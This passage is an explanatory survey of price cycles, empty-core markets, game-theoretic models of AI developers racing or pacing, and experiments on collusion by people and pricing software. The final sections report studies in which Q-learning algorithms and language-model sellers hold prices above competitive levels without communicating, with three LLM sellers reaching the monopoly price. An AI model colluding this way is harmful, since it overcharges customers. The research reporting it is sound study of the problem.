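In the cycle, a firm whose rival charges $5 or $6 responds with $4. The firms then take turns undercutting each other by a dollar until the price reaches $0, which is also the cost. At that point both firms want higher prices, but each wants the other to go first, because the firm that raises its price sells nothing until its rival has moved, and the rival can then undercut it and earn $8. So each firm chooses at random when its turn comes. If the firms are very patient, the firm stays at $0 with a probability of about 30% and raises its price to $5 with a probability of about 70%. Once one firm has raised its price, the other charges $4 and the undercutting resumes.

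A full cycle takes about 6.4 periods on average. Together, the firms earn about $4.67 per period, or 52% of what a monopolist would earn. They could earn much more by stopping at $3 and sharing the market. But each firm undercuts $3 because it expects the other to do so at the next turn, a mistrust that Maskin and Tirole call "self-justifying".

The same two firms, with the same customers and costs, could also keep the price at $3 forever if their expectations were different. Suppose each believes that its rival will match a price of $3 but will respond to a cut to $2 by charging $1. A firm that cuts to $2 earns $8 in the first period, then sells nothing in the second while its rival charges $1. It can bring the price back to $3 by raising its own price first, but then it sells nothing in the third period either. It earns $8 over the three periods, instead of the $13.50 it would have earned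 by keeping its price at $3.

Maskin and Tirole prove that both patterns exist quite generally when firms are patient and can change prices in small steps. The firms earn at least four-sevenths of the monopoly profit at a steady price, and at least half in a cycle where both firms follow the same strategy.

So the theory does not settle which pattern will appear. Maskin and Tirole suggest choosing by asking which patterns would last if the firms could negotiate at any point and switch to something better for both. Among the patterns in which both firms follow the same strategy, only the steady monopoly price passes this test. By that argument, a cycle suggests that the firms cannot negotiate. But firms that can negotiate might still cycle, agreeing on who raises its price first to avoid the costly standoff.

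### Is a cycle tacit collusion?

Maskin and Tirole write that their model "can be viewed as a theory of tacit collusion", because patient firms earn high profits in it. This description suits the steady price, which lasts only because each firm fears retaliation, but it suits the cycle less well. A firm in the cycle does not keep track of who cut first. It undercuts its rival at almost every opportunity, and by Maskin and Tirole's account it does so to win back customers, not to punish anyone.

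However, the price jump looks a little like cooperation. The firm that raises its price first gives up sales now because it expects its rival to follow, and customers pay more than they would if both firms kept their prices at cost.

Nakano (2026), in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*, objects to equating these cycles with the ones Edgeworth described. For Maskin and Tirole, a cycle is an equilibrium between forward-looking firms. Nakano reads Edgeworth as describing what happens when there is no equilibrium and each seller follows its immediate incentives. On her reading, the sellers have no shared understanding for an investigator to find. The disagreement is partly about how far ahead sellers look, which an investigator cannot tell from a price chart.

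Some cycles may fit neither explanation. Linder's *Price cycles in the German retail gasoline market* finds that daily petrol price cycles differ from the theoretical ones, and suggests that stations are charging different kinds of customers different prices at different hours.

### When no bargain holds

Edgeworth also thought of competition as making and breaking contracts. Nakano points out that Edgeworth corrected his earlier claim that two sellers facing many buyers would reach a final settlement. He came to think that some buyer could always gain by making a new contract with one of the sellers.

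Economists now use the theory of the core to analyse such situations. An arrangement is in the core if no group of buyers and sellers could do better by leaving it and trading among themselves. If no arrangement meets this condition, the market has an empty core. Lester Telser applied the idea to whole industries. In *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics* (1994), he argues that core theory does not deserve its reputation for being too abstract and that simple numerical examples can explain it.

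Suppose a ship costs $6 to sail and can carry two units of cargo. Ann, Ben and Cal each have one unit to send and would pay up to $5 to send it. Two ships are available, with different owners. Sailing one full ship creates a gain of $10 − $6 = $4. Sailing both ships to carry all three units creates a gain of only $15 − $12 = $3, so the best plan is to sail one ship and leave one customer's cargo behind.

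No division of the $4 is stable. Any two customers and one owner can make the whole $4 without the others, so they will reject any division that gives them less. That leaves nothing for the remaining customer and the other owner. The same reasoning applies to every choice of two customers and one owner, so a stable division would have to give everyone nothing, which is impossible because the shares must add up to $4.

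The bargaining would go round in circles. If Ann and Ben book a ship at $3 each, Cal can offer $3.50 for Ben's place, which lets Ann's fare fall to $2.50. Ben then offers to sail with Cal at $3 each. Cal accepts because it saves him 50 cents, and now Ann has to find a partner.

The problem arises because each voyage has a large cost that owners can avoid by not sailing, and the ships' capacity does not match demand. With a fourth customer, two full ships would sail and each customer could pay $3. If one ship could carry all three cargoes, each customer could pay $2, and no pair could do better by hiring a ship without the third.

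The problem also shrinks as the market grows. With 101 customers and plenty of ships, the best plan creates a gain of $200, while giving every pair enough to stay would take $202. If breaking away cost each pair 4 cents, no pair would gain by leaving an equal division. With three customers, the cost would have to be about $1.33. *Competition and the Core* (Telser, 1996) derives a more general result, in which a charge on firms that stay outside a central market restores the core.

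Some people conclude that industries with an empty core need cartels to function. If the two owners agreed on a fare and on whose turn it was to sail, the endless rebooking would stop and nobody would waste money sending a half-empty second ship. Defenders of shipping conferences, the cartels of liner companies, have made similar arguments. Telser (2016), in *Core Theory Finds the Line between Firm and Market*, describes an empty core as a situation that a firm can handle but a market cannot. That description would support a merger at least as well as a cartel.

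The case for allowing a cartel has several weaknesses. A cartel can break up in the same way as any other arrangement. If the owners charge $5 and split the $4 profit equally, the idle owner can offer two customers a fare of $4.50, earn $3 instead of $2, and leave those customers better off too. The cartel therefore needs legal backing, the threat of future retaliation, or something similar to hold it together. It may also cost the customers everything they stood to gain, since at a fare of $5 the owners keep the entire $4. Cancellation fees or long contracts could stop the rebooking and cost customers less than a cartel would. And since the owners know their costs better than any regulator does, almost any cartel could claim that its industry would be chaotic without it.

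An empty core does not prove that people will fail to agree, either. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) discusses a dispute over the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. Aivazian and Callen constructed an example with three firms and an empty core, and concluded that the theorem cannot be proved in such cases. Ronald Coase replied in a comment. If Aivazian and Callen are right that an empty core undermines private bargains, it should also undermine the bargain that forms a cartel.

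### What this would mean for AI prices

The theories predict quite different prices for access to AI models.

| Theory | When it applies | What prices would do |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth | Sellers have a little spare capacity and expect rivals' current prices to last | Fall slowly through small cuts, then jump; the more spare capacity, the deeper the fall |
| Randomised pricing | Capacity is the same, but sellers anticipate one another | Move up and down with no pattern that rivals could exploit |
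| Kreps and Scheinkman | Sellers choose their capacity with later prices in mind | Stay steady, between cost and the monopoly level |
| Maskin and Tirole, cycle | Sellers set prices in turn, and each expects to be undercut | Fall to cost in small steps, stay there for a while, then jump |
| Maskin and Tirole, steady price | Sellers set prices in turn, and each expects a high price to last unless it cuts first | Stay high, apart from a short price war if someone cuts |
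| Empty core | Capacity comes in large units with costs that sellers can avoid, and it does not fit demand | Never settle, as customers keep switching and deals keep collapsing |

Edgeworth's argument applies only if customers regard the leading models as close substitutes and developers cannot add computing capacity quickly. Total capacity must also fall within a narrow range, which for five equal developers is 100% to 125% of demand. In a market where both capacity and demand grow fast, total capacity might stay within that range for only a few months.

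Developers can also use spare computing capacity to train new models, because many of the chips that serve customers can do both. This makes cycles shallower. If each unit of capacity in the first example were worth $4 for training, sellers would stop undercutting at $8 instead of $6.67. A developer short of capacity can tighten its usage limits without changing its price, so a researcher who tracked only list prices might miss part of a cycle.

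Maskin and Tirole assume that firms respond to each other in turn, which is plausible for published prices because they usually stay in place for a while. They also assume that the product does not change, which is much less plausible here, since a new model can change both the quality of what a developer sells and the cost of supplying it. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence of a cycle, because falling costs would produce them too. Better evidence would be a developer sharply raising the price of an unchanged model, its rivals soon following, and a series of small cuts afterwards.

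Open-weight models make such a jump less attractive, because the companies that sell access to them have no reason to follow a price increase. The leading developers could raise prices only by as much as customers would pay for a better model.

Idle data centres could mean that developers have overbuilt and are about to cut prices, or that spare capacity is helping to keep prices high. Maskin and Tirole also describe an extension of their model in which firms build capacity they never use, only to keep the threat of a price war believable.

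The empty core seems to fit AI markets least well. Training a model is a large avoidable cost, but the finished model can serve any number of customers if there is enough computing capacity, so training resembles the ship with room for everyone. Data centres do have limited room, but most of their cost can't be avoided once they exist. The ship example comes closest to applying before construction, when a few very large customers are deciding whose project to commit to. Even then, customers who can rent capacity in small amounts don't have to fill a whole data centre between them. Developers who wanted to defend a price cartel on these grounds would have to show that their avoidable costs came in such large units and that long contracts could not solve the problem.

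## Theory: rivalry over the speed of AI development

Firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but developers that race to build more capable AI can't undo their advances. A burst of racing therefore leaves the industry with more capable AI than before, even if the developers slow down again afterwards. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that ruins all of them.

This shared danger gives AI developers a reason to hold back that rival petrol stations don't have. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and try to explain why developers might all keep racing when each would rather they all slowed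 down.

### One race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution p between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − p wins. Its AI succeeds with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

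Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same p, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth pe more to it than losing. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

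p = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Below that point, twice as many teams means half as much precaution.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To win, the second team would have to cut its precautions to p − Δ, where p is the leader's level. Its payoff would then be p − Δ, compared with p(1 − e) if the leader wins. The second team gains nothing by this if p is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower). A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead.

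The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

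The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a surprising result. Knowing only their own capability can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, two teams face a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both.

The teams in this model choose their precautions once and don't interact again, so no team can hold back on condition that the others do too. The model shows why a race can be dangerous, but not whether the threat of future racing would prevent one.

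### Does unsafe development settle or cycle?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who, over time, copy whichever behaviour has earned more. In each round of a race, a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is v times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which developers share if they finish together. Developers can also earn a smaller benefit b in each round. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability q.

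When the prize is large and close, the payoffs along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers who need W rounds to finish each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and each earn (1 − q) × vB/(2W). Both are therefore better off working safely if

q > 1 − 1/v.

But the copying process tends to favour the behaviour that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safety spreads only if

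q > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to work safely without any outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk. Adding more teams raises the upper threshold, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race.

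Developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move don't change this result, because an unsafe rival still finishes first. The length of the race matters much more. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit in each round at 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and unsafe development dominates over a wide range of risks. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and safe developers generally take over.

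These populations usually settle on one kind of behaviour for given risks and speeds, although mistakes and experiments occasionally move developers to the other. Han and colleagues report long-run averages, which can't show the order in which behaviour changes. Still, a population that works unsafely most of the time has little time left for the safe phase of a regular cycle.

Cycles appear when the model includes regulators who respond to what developers do. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators incur a cost to enforce safety rules and earn a reward for catching developers who break them. When most developers comply, there are few violators to catch, so regulators stop enforcing. Unsafe development then returns until the rewards of enforcement again exceed its cost, and renewed enforcement leads developers to comply again. With the parameter values used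 in the paper's simulations, on average about two-thirds of developers comply and one-third of regulators enforce the rules. The paper calls this pattern a stable limit cycle. But when every user trusts the AI, the size of the swings depends on the initial shares of compliant developers and enforcing regulators, so the model doesn't predict how large they would be.

Users can break the cycle by refusing to adopt AI when regulators have a reputation for being lax. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so regulators gain from enforcing the rules even if every developer complies. This works only if enforcement is cheap. In the paper's examples, where a regulator receives funding of 4, users' conditional trust sustains safe development when enforcement costs 0.5, but not when it costs 5.

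Restraint in AI development could fail in a similar way if outside evaluators became less thorough after a long period without violations. The evaluators' incentives would cause the failure, even if the developers had never reached an understanding with each other.

### Firms that can speed up and slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. The safety threshold is the highest capability AI can reach without posing a danger. It rises steadily as safety research advances, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms "pace" if they advance only as fast as the threshold.

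Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate b, and the safety threshold moves at a fraction g of full speed. If both firms race at full speed instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)a, which is a larger gain because its rival does not speed up too.

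In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant above the threshold. If this risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is worthwhile even when both firms do it, and they can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)a, they can't sustain constant racing, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. Between these levels, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

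In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing to racing, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain nothing. The threat of racing can sustain pacing, just as the threat of a price war can sustain a high price. As with Maskin and Tirole's price cycles, the same firms facing the same conditions could end up either racing or pacing.

Under some conditions, the firms can do even better by taking turns to develop AI faster than the safety threshold allows. They are then cooperating for profit and accepting some extra risk, but an observer might mistake the bursts of speed and changes of leader for a collapse of restraint.

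*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a numerical example to compare racing with a common limit on research. In the example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one developer slowed down, the benefit would be much smaller, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

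The figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest to make the developers race at the assumed speed. His common rule also ignores what customers lose from delay. The example is more useful for comparing the causes of racing than for predicting how long AI development will take.

### How quickly rivals need to notice

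A simple calculation shows how much delay in detection an understanding on pace could survive. Suppose that a developer earns s a month while everyone holds back, and d a month while it secretly speeds up. After L months the others find out, everyone races from then on, and the developer earns r a month. If δ is the monthly discount factor, holding back is worth s/(1 − δ), and speeding up is worth

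[d(1 − δ^L) + rδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Restraint therefore holds if

δ^L ≥ (d − s)/(d − r).

Suppose s is $10 million a month, d is $14 million and r is $6 million, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The right side of the condition is then 0.5. Holding back is worth $100 million to a firm. Speeding up is worth $97.5 million if the others notice after six months and $101.7 million if they notice after seven, so a firm gains from speeding up only if the others take at least seven months to notice.

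A monthly discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% a month, far above ordinary borrowing costs. At 10% a year, restraint would survive a delay of up to 87 months. But the risk that an outsider displaces the rivals also lowers the factor. A 9% monthly chance of displacement, combined with ordinary interest, brings it to about 0.9. Adding a further 10% monthly chance lowers the factor to 0.81 and the longest tolerable delay to three months.

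The table shows how other changes affect the result, with money in millions of dollars a month.

| Situation | s | d | r | δ | Longest delay, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Further 10% monthly chance that the rivalry ends | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Secret progress is worth more | 10 | 18 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 |
| A cheat keeps much of its lead after the others find out | 10 | 14 | 9 | 0.90 | 2 |
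| Outsiders take business from developers that hold back | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Developers expect racing to bring a serious risk of catastrophe | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0.90 | 15 |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that developers detect every breach and never suspect an innocent rival. If the evidence were ambiguous, as in Green and Porter's model, they might start racing when nobody had cheated. They could slow down again later, but from a more dangerous starting point.

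### What makes restraint break down

Developers can train a model months before they release it, so one that breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead before its rivals notice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing survives a mid-range risk only if this detection lag is short enough. With a constant risk and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, as above, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.2 units if the risk is 0.7 and 0.6 units if it is 0.9. Once the risk reaches 1, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

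Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. If detection is slow, a firm loses more by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may stop on an agreed date. If detection is faster, each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and the joint stop fails. In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Once detection is fast enough to prevent the joint stop, it has to become about four times faster still before a firm is willing to stop first and rely on its rival to follow.

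The type of information matters too. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but restraint depends on knowing whether rivals have kept their commitments. An evaluator could in principle report only whether a developer has kept its commitments, without revealing how capable its models are. That might be difficult if the commitment is a limit on capability.

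If being first brings a lasting advantage, a developer that cheats has less to fear from discovery. In the calculation, restraint fails however quickly cheating is discovered if a developer earns as much afterwards as it did while everyone held back. Gan estimates that the contest to be first accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if that chance is 25%. The rest comes from developers ignoring part of the danger they create.

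Sharing the prize weakens this incentive. In Gan's model, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead. In practice, open releases are often late and incomplete, and they help foreign rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and mergers between teams, but these could also reduce price competition.

Restraint is harder to sustain when developers know the race will end soon. No time remains to punish cheating in the last month, so nothing deters it. Developers then have less reason to hold back in the month before, and so on. In the starting case, with cheating detected after three months, a developer that expects its rivals to hold back until the end gains by cheating once seven months or fewer remain. Rivals that expect this will want to cheat even earlier.

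This is less of a problem when the end date is uncertain. Laboratory races use the same idea. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never know that a round is the last, although the chance of ending still makes future rounds less valuable. Fear may also increase as the end approaches. In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, so the temptation to speed up and the reason to slow down would both be strongest at about the same time.

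**Unequal positions.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between two states, in which the frontrunner can pause because it is ahead, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the trailing firm always races to catch up. The leader may slow down and let it catch up, but keeps racing if safety research is too far behind.

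A clear lead can also make restraint easier, because the leader can take more precautions without losing first place. A rival may also need more time to catch up than the length of the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, which becomes harder as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Equal rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on terms but have less time to respond to a breach.

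Developers that jointly slow down may lose customers to companies that don't, and each new competitor is another that could win the race. The group has some protection from outsiders that depend on copying the leaders, because they will slow down when the leaders do. Legal limits that apply to every developer would protect the group more, at least within one country.

Even without new entrants, a pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows, because a cheat needs less time to overtake the others. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries can sustain a pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. If both countries carry out matching safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last about 25 months. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, but the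 mechanism would also apply to companies, whose monitoring might be good enough at the start of a pause but not two years later.

A developer that thinks the risk is low may prefer racing even if it trusts its rivals completely. With the values used for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that puts the risk at 0.4 would rather race than pace, while one that puts it at 0.9 would pace if its rival did. Better monitoring wouldn't settle their disagreement about the risk, because neither firm is hiding what it does.

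Evidence that both sides accept, such as a serious accident or test results from an evaluator they trust, might settle a disagreement over how large the danger is. Developers could also agree to penalties without resolving that disagreement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises work by Han and others on penalties that apply only to developers that have voluntarily promised to work safely. In their model, these penalties reduce unsafe work where it harms developers as a group, without discouraging useful risk-taking where the danger is low. Such a scheme still depends on enough developers signing up.

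Fear of disaster can also weaken the threat of retaliation that holds an arrangement together, because a developer that fears the consequences of racing may be unwilling to race even after a rival cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this doesn't undermine pacing when both firms face the same high risk, because each has its own reason to slow down. But if only one of them believes the risk is high, the other may expect that it can speed up without provoking a response.

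## Experiments with people and pricing software

In theory, the same few firms can compete, collude or cycle between the two, depending on what each expects the others to do. Experimenters can observe which happens in a market where they set costs and demand, and therefore know the competitive and monopoly prices. They also decide whether the sellers may talk to each other. Researchers who study real industries rarely know any of this for certain. However, the sellers in experiments are usually students playing for an hour, or software with nothing at stake.

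### Group size and talk

People who can't talk to each other seldom collude in groups of more than three. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied markets of two to five sellers who chose how much to produce, and found that pairs held their output down more than groups of four did. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later experiments with the same pattern. Many laboratory markets are short, but Friedman and colleagues (2015) let groups of two and three sellers play for 1,200 rounds. The markets were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds, then slowly became more collusive.

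Talk between sellers makes a large difference. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) recruited 168 students to act as sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each group faced 300 simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 100 for one unit, and production was free. The seller with the lowest price won every buyer, and sellers that tied for the lowest price shared the buyers. Most groups played one phase without communication and then a second with a minute of online chat before each round. Each phase lasted at least 20 rounds, then had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round.

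| Sellers | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat | Gain from chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

The chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.83. The basic condition for sustaining the monopoly price, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, therefore holds for up to six sellers but not for eight, whether or not they can talk. But groups of four without chat priced close to cost, and groups of eight with chat charged 55 on average. The groups of four were patient enough to collude, so they more likely failed because they struggled to agree on a price and trust each other to charge it.

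Groups of four sellers gained the most from talking. Pairs already did fairly well without it, and large groups had trouble keeping to their agreements. This could explain why prosecuted cartels often have more members than theory would suggest, since the firms that collude most easily have the least need to meet. However, there were only six groups of each size, and the difference between the gains for four sellers and for two was only marginally significant. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) makes the same argument using markets in which sellers chose quantities.

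The groups with chat did not swing regularly between high and low prices. When four sellers sold at 100, they did so again in the next round 95% of the time. After their price fell below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 1% for groups of eight. Collusion broke down more easily than it re-formed, although a phase of 24 rounds leaves little time for recovery.

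Sellers who could talk to each other often called off a price war. In 19 cases a seller cheated by cutting its price from 100 to 99, and in eight of them the group kept the price at 99 or more in the next round. One group of eight charged 100 for 12 rounds until a seller undercut the rest. The others threatened a price war, accepted an apology and carried on. Sellers cheated again in each of the next three rounds, and when one finally charged zero as a punishment, it was too late to restore the high price. The group had forgiven cheating so often that its threat no longer worked, as the objection to Green and Porter's theory predicts. Five other groups avoided the problem by taking turns to charge 99 while everyone else charged 100, and none of their members cheated.

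Talking also affects prices after it ends. Six further groups of four could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price fell only from 89 to 67, while groups that had never talked averaged 6. A ban on meetings may therefore achieve little in an industry with four or five leading firms if they have already agreed on terms.

Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, used machine learning to analyse what sellers wrote to each other in a cartel experiment. Messages raised prices only if they were very explicit about how the cartel would behave, and the effect disappeared if a seller openly distanced themselves from the plan.

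### When players can't see what a rival did

Fonseca and Normann's sellers saw every price after each round, so nobody could cheat in secret. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) tested imperfect monitoring with 240 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In each round, two players each chose a low or a high output. Each earned 25 points if both chose low and 16 if both chose high. If only one chose high, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

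The players did not see each other's choices, only a number that averaged 20 if both had chosen low output, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with random noise added. In the table, a payoff of 0 is what players earn if both always choose high output, and 1 is what they earn if both always choose low output.

| Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | Highest payoff that theory allows | Average payoff |
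|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Players saw no number at all | 0 | 0.27 |

Players cooperated less when the information was noisier, as Green and Porter's theory implies, but cooperation fell much more gradually than predicted. They cooperated less than the theory allows when the information was good, and more than it allows when the information was poor. With experience, players cooperated less in the games where theory rules cooperation out and more in the other games, so some of the unexpected cooperation might disappear with practice.

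Most players seemed to choose low output if the latest number was above some cut-off, and high output otherwise. Punishment therefore ended as soon as the number recovered, whereas price wars in Green and Porter's model last a fixed time. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) found that players were slower to punish when their information was noisy, which helped them to keep cooperating. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, using a game that sometimes changed players' moves at random. Real firms may therefore start fewer price wars over ambiguous evidence than the theory suggests.

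Being able to react quickly doesn't always help sellers collude. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long sellers had to wait before changing their output. With noisy prices, collusion eventually broke down when the wait was very short or very long, but not when it was in between. A long wait delays punishment for cheating, while a very short one may lead sellers to start a price war on too little evidence.

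### Software that learns by trial and error

In early experiments with pricing software, the sellers were algorithms that began with no knowledge of the market. Most used Q-learning. The software keeps a table that estimates how much profit each possible price will eventually bring, given the prices charged in the previous round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

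new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Suppose the learning rate, α, is 0.15 and the discount factor, δ, is 0.95. If the old estimate was $4.00, the round's profit was $0.30 and the best estimate for the next round is $4.20, the new estimate is about $4.04.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that two such competing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both returned to the high price. Klein (2021) had the algorithms set prices in turn, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. The algorithms could settle on a steady high price with few prices to choose from, but with more, they increasingly ended up in Edgeworth cycles. Even then, prices stayed above the competitive level on average.

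One objection is that this kind of learning is too slow to matter in practice. Researchers commonly stop training only when the algorithms' preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need more than 11 years for that final check alone.

Another objection is that the high prices may result from a failure to learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which prices look collusive because the algorithms have not experimented enough. Software that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would earn more. The retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed is evidence against this explanation in the market they studied. The design of the software still matters, however, and Lee also cites Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that prices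 depend on whether an algorithm learns only from the price it charged or also from what other prices would have earned.

Defenders of the research can reply that a company could train its software in a simulation before using it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, offer some evidence that collusion learned with one partner may not carry over to another. They first trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms together, then matched one of them with a seller run by a language model. None of the 20 matches settled within 1,000 rounds. On average, the lower of the two prices ended about 2% above the competitive price if the trained algorithm had stopped learning, and about 8% above it if the algorithm was still learning.

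### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period to set prices, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. In Keppo and colleagues' main test, two sellers run by the same DeepSeek model settled after 195 rounds on average at a price 22% above the competitive one. The researchers told the sellers their costs and a discount factor of 0.95, but not how demand worked. The sellers could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate.

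Keppo and colleagues then added more sellers, with ten runs for each group size. They compared all the results with the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the competitive price for each group size, calculated from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Amount above the competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
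|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, which groups of people rarely manage without communicating. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion, though by less than the original figures of 11% and 3% suggest. The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so it may understate what most customers would have paid.

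Results also differ greatly from one model to another. Lee put four sellers in each market and ran them on the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each model used as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The results concern software acting as a shop's pricing manager and are not evidence about how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI set their own prices.

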